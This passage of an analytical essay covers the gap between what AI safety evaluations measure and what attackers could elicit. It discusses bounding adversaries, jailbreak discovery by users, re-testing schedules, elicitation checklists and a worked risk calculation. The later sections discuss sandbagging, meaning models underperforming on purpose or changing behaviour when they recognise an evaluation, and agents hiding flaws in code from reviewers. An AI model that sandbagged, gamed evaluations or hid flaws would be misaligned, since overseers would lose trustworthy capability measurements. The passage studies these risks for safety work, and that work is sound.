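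METR didn't feel able to defend a full set of thresholds. It suggested only, as a very conservative starting point, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. GPT-5 had a horizon of more than two hours by METR's later method, so this starting point no longer helps with new models.

### Outmatching the attacker

Latent capability is hard to bound because it is the most a model can do under any method available to an attacker. Redwood Research proposes that the developer instead appoint a "bounding adversary", a test team at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all lone-wolf terrorists combined and be more skilled individually. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists presumably can't either.

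This works best against weak attackers. The 100 contractors would put in about eight person-years over four weeks, while one terrorist working full time for two years puts in two. A state programme with 500 staff puts in 1,500 over three years, and no developer will match that before a release.

Ordinary users are a less obvious problem, because there are so many of them that one may find a trick the testers missed. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) compares capability testing with jailbreaking, or finding prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. Developers typically test extensively for jailbreaks before release, yet users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days. If 100 testers each have a 1% chance of finding some trick, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it. If 10,000 users each have a 0.1% chance, at least one will almost certainly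 find it. Most of those users mean no harm, but once one of them publishes the trick, an attacker can copy it.

Redwood responds that the test team can read the same publications as a lone attacker, so it stays ahead. This is true only if the team tests the model again. Redwood therefore limits the comparison to a fixed model in fixed conditions, and recommends that the team forecast improvements as well as re-test.

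*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the opposite objection, that putting in more effort than the attacker would is "likely too conservative" and a poor use of resources that could improve safety in other ways. It does not specify how much effort is appropriate. The objection seems strongest where safeguards are cheap, since adopting them could cost a developer less than showing that they are unnecessary.

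### Testing again after release

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot. Repeating the evaluation lets the developer use a smaller margin, because the margin then has to cover only the time until the developer can act on the next result.

Suppose better methods double the horizon that an attacker could get from a fixed model every d months. A margin that allows for an M-fold increase lasts

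d × log₂(M) months.

If d is 12 and M is 2, the margin lasts 12 months. If the new test takes one month and the developer then needs two more to strengthen its safeguards, the test has to start within nine months. The six-month rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy relied only on the calendar, but a developer could also test whenever somebody publishes a much better harness.

Re-testing helps only while the developer still controls every copy of the model. Even then, the developer discovers the problem only after users have had access to the better method for some time.

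Developers also have little commercial reason to keep working on last year's model once a better one is on sale. If they rerun an old model in its old harness, the score will hardly change and they will learn almost nothing. A useful re-test needs people who would otherwise work on the newest model.

METR suggests that when a model crosses an early-warning threshold, the right response is often to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. It also warns that developers could design the new tests to produce the result they want, so it wants independent experts to scrutinise any changes to the tests.

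### A checklist for elicitation experiments

On July 16, 2025, AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments. Before that, its teams had used inconsistent methods, and lessons from one model or task were hard to apply to another.

The protocol includes a checklist of best practices. The AI Security Institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must not test a set-up on the data they used to improve it. The checklist also covers severe failures, the use of tools and prompting techniques that the team may not have tried. Researchers report their results in a common format and include attempts that didn't raise the score.

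The failed attempts help in judging how much of the gap remains. If ten teams each try a different technique and one gains 10 points while the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 1 point. Someone who reads only the successful report would expect 10. A complete record also shows whether gains are becoming rarer as effort increases, which a single score can't show. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that pass rates give no information about the return on each further unit of engineering effort.

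NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, has since built on AISI's protocol. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing test items into three separate sets. Testers explore the model's behaviour on two to five items, adjust their set-up on 70 to 80% of the items, and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score.

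This prevents testers from tuning their set-up to the questions they will report, but it makes small tests very imprecise. With 100 items, about 25 remain for the final score. If the model passes half of them, the standard error is 10 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%. A test this small could not reliably detect an 8-point gain like METR's. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that testers with many items don't need to use so many for tuning. But tests of dangerous skills often have few items because experts have to write them.

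A tester could complete every item on a checklist and still miss a method that an attacker finds a year later. AISI treats norms for the more creative parts of elicitation as still evolving. The network's document also excludes agent testing and the interpretation of results, so someone deciding whether a hacking agent is too dangerous would have to look elsewhere for guidance on both.

### The dispute over upper bounds

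These proposals would be much easier to apply if testers could say how capable a model might become with more effort. Some people doubt that anyone can. Suppose someone claims that a strong team could get one of today's best models to do nearly all of today's AI research, given four years and a tenth of the computing used to train that model. Most people who work on AI risk would probably call this false, but nobody has tried comparably hard with a recent model and failed, partly because developers replace their models so quickly.

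Testing the doubters' claim would require freezing a model and paying several independent teams to improve its performance for years. A cheaper experiment would apply the best methods of 2026 to an open model from 2024. If performance improved much more than testers expected in 2024, that would be evidence that the model had a large reserve of untapped capability. A small improvement would be evidence against such a reserve, though methods from 2028 might still reveal one.

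In 2024, Apollo Research wrote that evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and no way to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. It still thinks more money, people and time could close what it calls the evals gap, the shortage of safety tests good enough for the decisions that depend on them.

A modest goal for closing the elicitation gap is a probabilistic bound, since testers can't guarantee a result against every future method. They might conclude, for example, that there is a 95% chance that a group with $2 million and two years could not get a model above a given score. Whether they can do this depends on how regular the gains from elicitation are. Past gains are a good guide if a new harness usually improves every model's performance a little, but a poor one if a new method occasionally multiplies one model's performance by ten and does nothing for another.

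The best evidence for regularity comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which estimates the high end of the scores that a large population of models reached after post-training, for each level of pre-training compute. For most tasks, this boundary followed a simple S-shaped curve and stayed stable over time, but in mathematical reasoning it kept moving up.

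That exception matters because nobody knows whether dangerous skills behave like mathematics or like the stable tasks. The boundary is also based on what developers have achieved across many models, and a determined attacker might get further with one of them. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts show that such estimates can be too low, since even the high-elicitation version was 16 points too low on Cybench.

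A probabilistic bound needs a record of predictions made in advance. If testers give each model a 5% chance of exceeding its bound, about one model in twenty should exceed it. Even if none of the first 20 models did, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Testers would need 59 models in a row to stay within their bounds to have 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and more if one new method could push many models past their bounds at once. Reporting scores as a function of compute, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, would at least let testers base each prediction on a curve, and a minimum informative budget would show where the curve flattens.

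Others deny that today's models have much unused capability. They argue that developers already use reinforcement learning to bring out most of the capability that is easy to elicit, and that waiting for the next model usually helps more than improving the current one's harness. METR's results support this view, since it got only a small gain on GPT-4 and no clear advantage from Claude Code or Codex. But METR tried a limited set of methods on a few models, and both Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 are evidence against the view. Establishing it would require many teams using different methods to level off at about the same score on the same model, preferably on dangerous tasks that the developer hadn't already trained it to do.

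Some of the disagreement is about whether teaching a model new skills counts as elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves the term for training that makes a model more reliable at what it can already produce within a limited budget. Four years of post-training would probably add new skills too, so someone could deny that the model has much hidden capability and still agree that a well-funded group could make it dangerous.

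### An invented decision

Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of 4 hours, and the developer's capability threshold is 16 hours. The relevant attacker could reach a horizon equal to the measured one multiplied by an unknown factor F. Past experience suggests that F has a median of 2 and that its logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.7. F therefore lies between about 1 and 4 two-thirds of the time. It falls below 1 in about 16% of cases, which allows for cheating and other errors that inflate the score.

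The model is above the threshold if F is more than 4. With a measured horizon m and a threshold T, the probability is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(T/2m) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ln(16/8) is 0.693, which is 0.99 standard deviations, so P is about 16%. If σ were 0.35, the same distance would be 1.98 standard deviations and P would fall to about 2.4%.

The highest P that the developer should tolerate without safeguards is again C/H, their cost divided by the harm they would prevent. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the tolerance is 5%. The developer then needs the safeguards when σ is 0.7 but not when it is 0.35, although the model and its score are the same. Solving the equation for m gives the highest measured horizon at which the developer can do without them:

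m = (T/2) × e^(−zσ),

where z is 1.645 for a tolerance of 5%.

| Harm as a multiple of the cost of safeguards | Tolerance | Highest acceptable horizon, σ = 0.7 | Highest acceptable horizon, σ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4.4 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9 hours | 2.7 hours |

At a tolerance of 5%, halving the uncertainty raises the limit from 2.5 hours to 4.5. A developer that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for research on elicitation gaps. But if the research showed that the median factor was 3, with σ at 0.35, the probability of exceeding the threshold would rise to about 21%.

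The example also suggests a limit on how much elicitation is worth paying for. With σ at 0.7, the developer would adopt the safeguards and pay C. If it could learn for certain whether the model was above the threshold, it would pay C only 16% of the time. That knowledge is therefore worth at most 84% of C, and ordinary testing is worth less.

All of this assumes that whoever chooses the safeguards takes the whole harm into account. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, its own tolerance rises from 5% to 50%, and it will release the model without safeguards in either case. An outside body could correct this by setting the tolerance instead of the developer.

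### Where the calculation fails

Nobody knows the distribution of F. The formula is standard in manufacturing. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), for example, divides a process's distance from its approval threshold by the uncertainty of the estimate. But a factory can measure more parts from the same process, whereas each new AI model may have a different elicitation gap.

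Rare large gains add the most risk. If F follows the narrower distribution (σ = 0.35) in 95% of cases, and in the other 5% somebody finds a method that multiplies the horizon by 10, the probability that the 4-hour model exceeds the threshold rises from 2.4% to about 7%. The highest acceptable horizon at a tolerance of 5% falls from 4.5 hours to 1.6, because above 1.6 hours the rare method alone would put the model over the threshold, and its 5% probability uses up the whole tolerance. A sample of 20 or 30 past models might not include any such case.

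The measured horizon is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a standard deviation of about 0.37 on the logarithmic scale. Combining this with a σ of 0.35 for the gap gives a total of 0.51, which raises the probability from 2.4% to about 9%. Better knowledge of elicitation would not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on too few long tasks.

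Sandbagging breaks the calculation differently, because the model influences its own measured score. F could be largest for the most dangerous models if they are also the best at hiding their abilities. Redwood Research argues that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its low scores there may look suspicious, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. This is somewhat reassuring when testers know what scores to expect, but less so for unusual abilities, such as evading a monitor, where they have little to compare a low score with. Redwood also thought that the models of the time could barely reason about deceiving their testers, but this argument has weakened now that Anthropic has seen models recognise evaluations and change their behaviour.

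One response is to choose safeguards that work whatever the model can do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case for an agent that writes code. If such an agent can underperform on purpose, every statement about its capability contains an error that nobody can measure, so the case relies on physical safeguards and on checking the code the agent produces. This only partly avoids the need for a capability score, because the checks still depend on one capability, the agent's ability to hide flaws. An agent that is much better at hiding flaws than its reviewers are at finding them could still get bad code through.

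When a developer publishes a model's weights, the main problem is that elicitation can improve after release. Suppose the median factor doubles every year as outsiders find better methods, and σ stays at 0.7. The probability that the 4-hour model exceeds the threshold is then 16% at release, 50% after one year and 84% after two. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards as the probability rises, but one that publishes the weights has to base its decision on the later figures.

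The harm might not grow as quickly as those probabilities, because by then attackers may have better open models to choose from, as OpenAI argued about gpt-oss, and defenders may have improved. But publishing the weights is irreversible, and a developer that holds them back can still publish them once the evidence is reassuring. The comparison of C with H leaves out the value of keeping that choice open.
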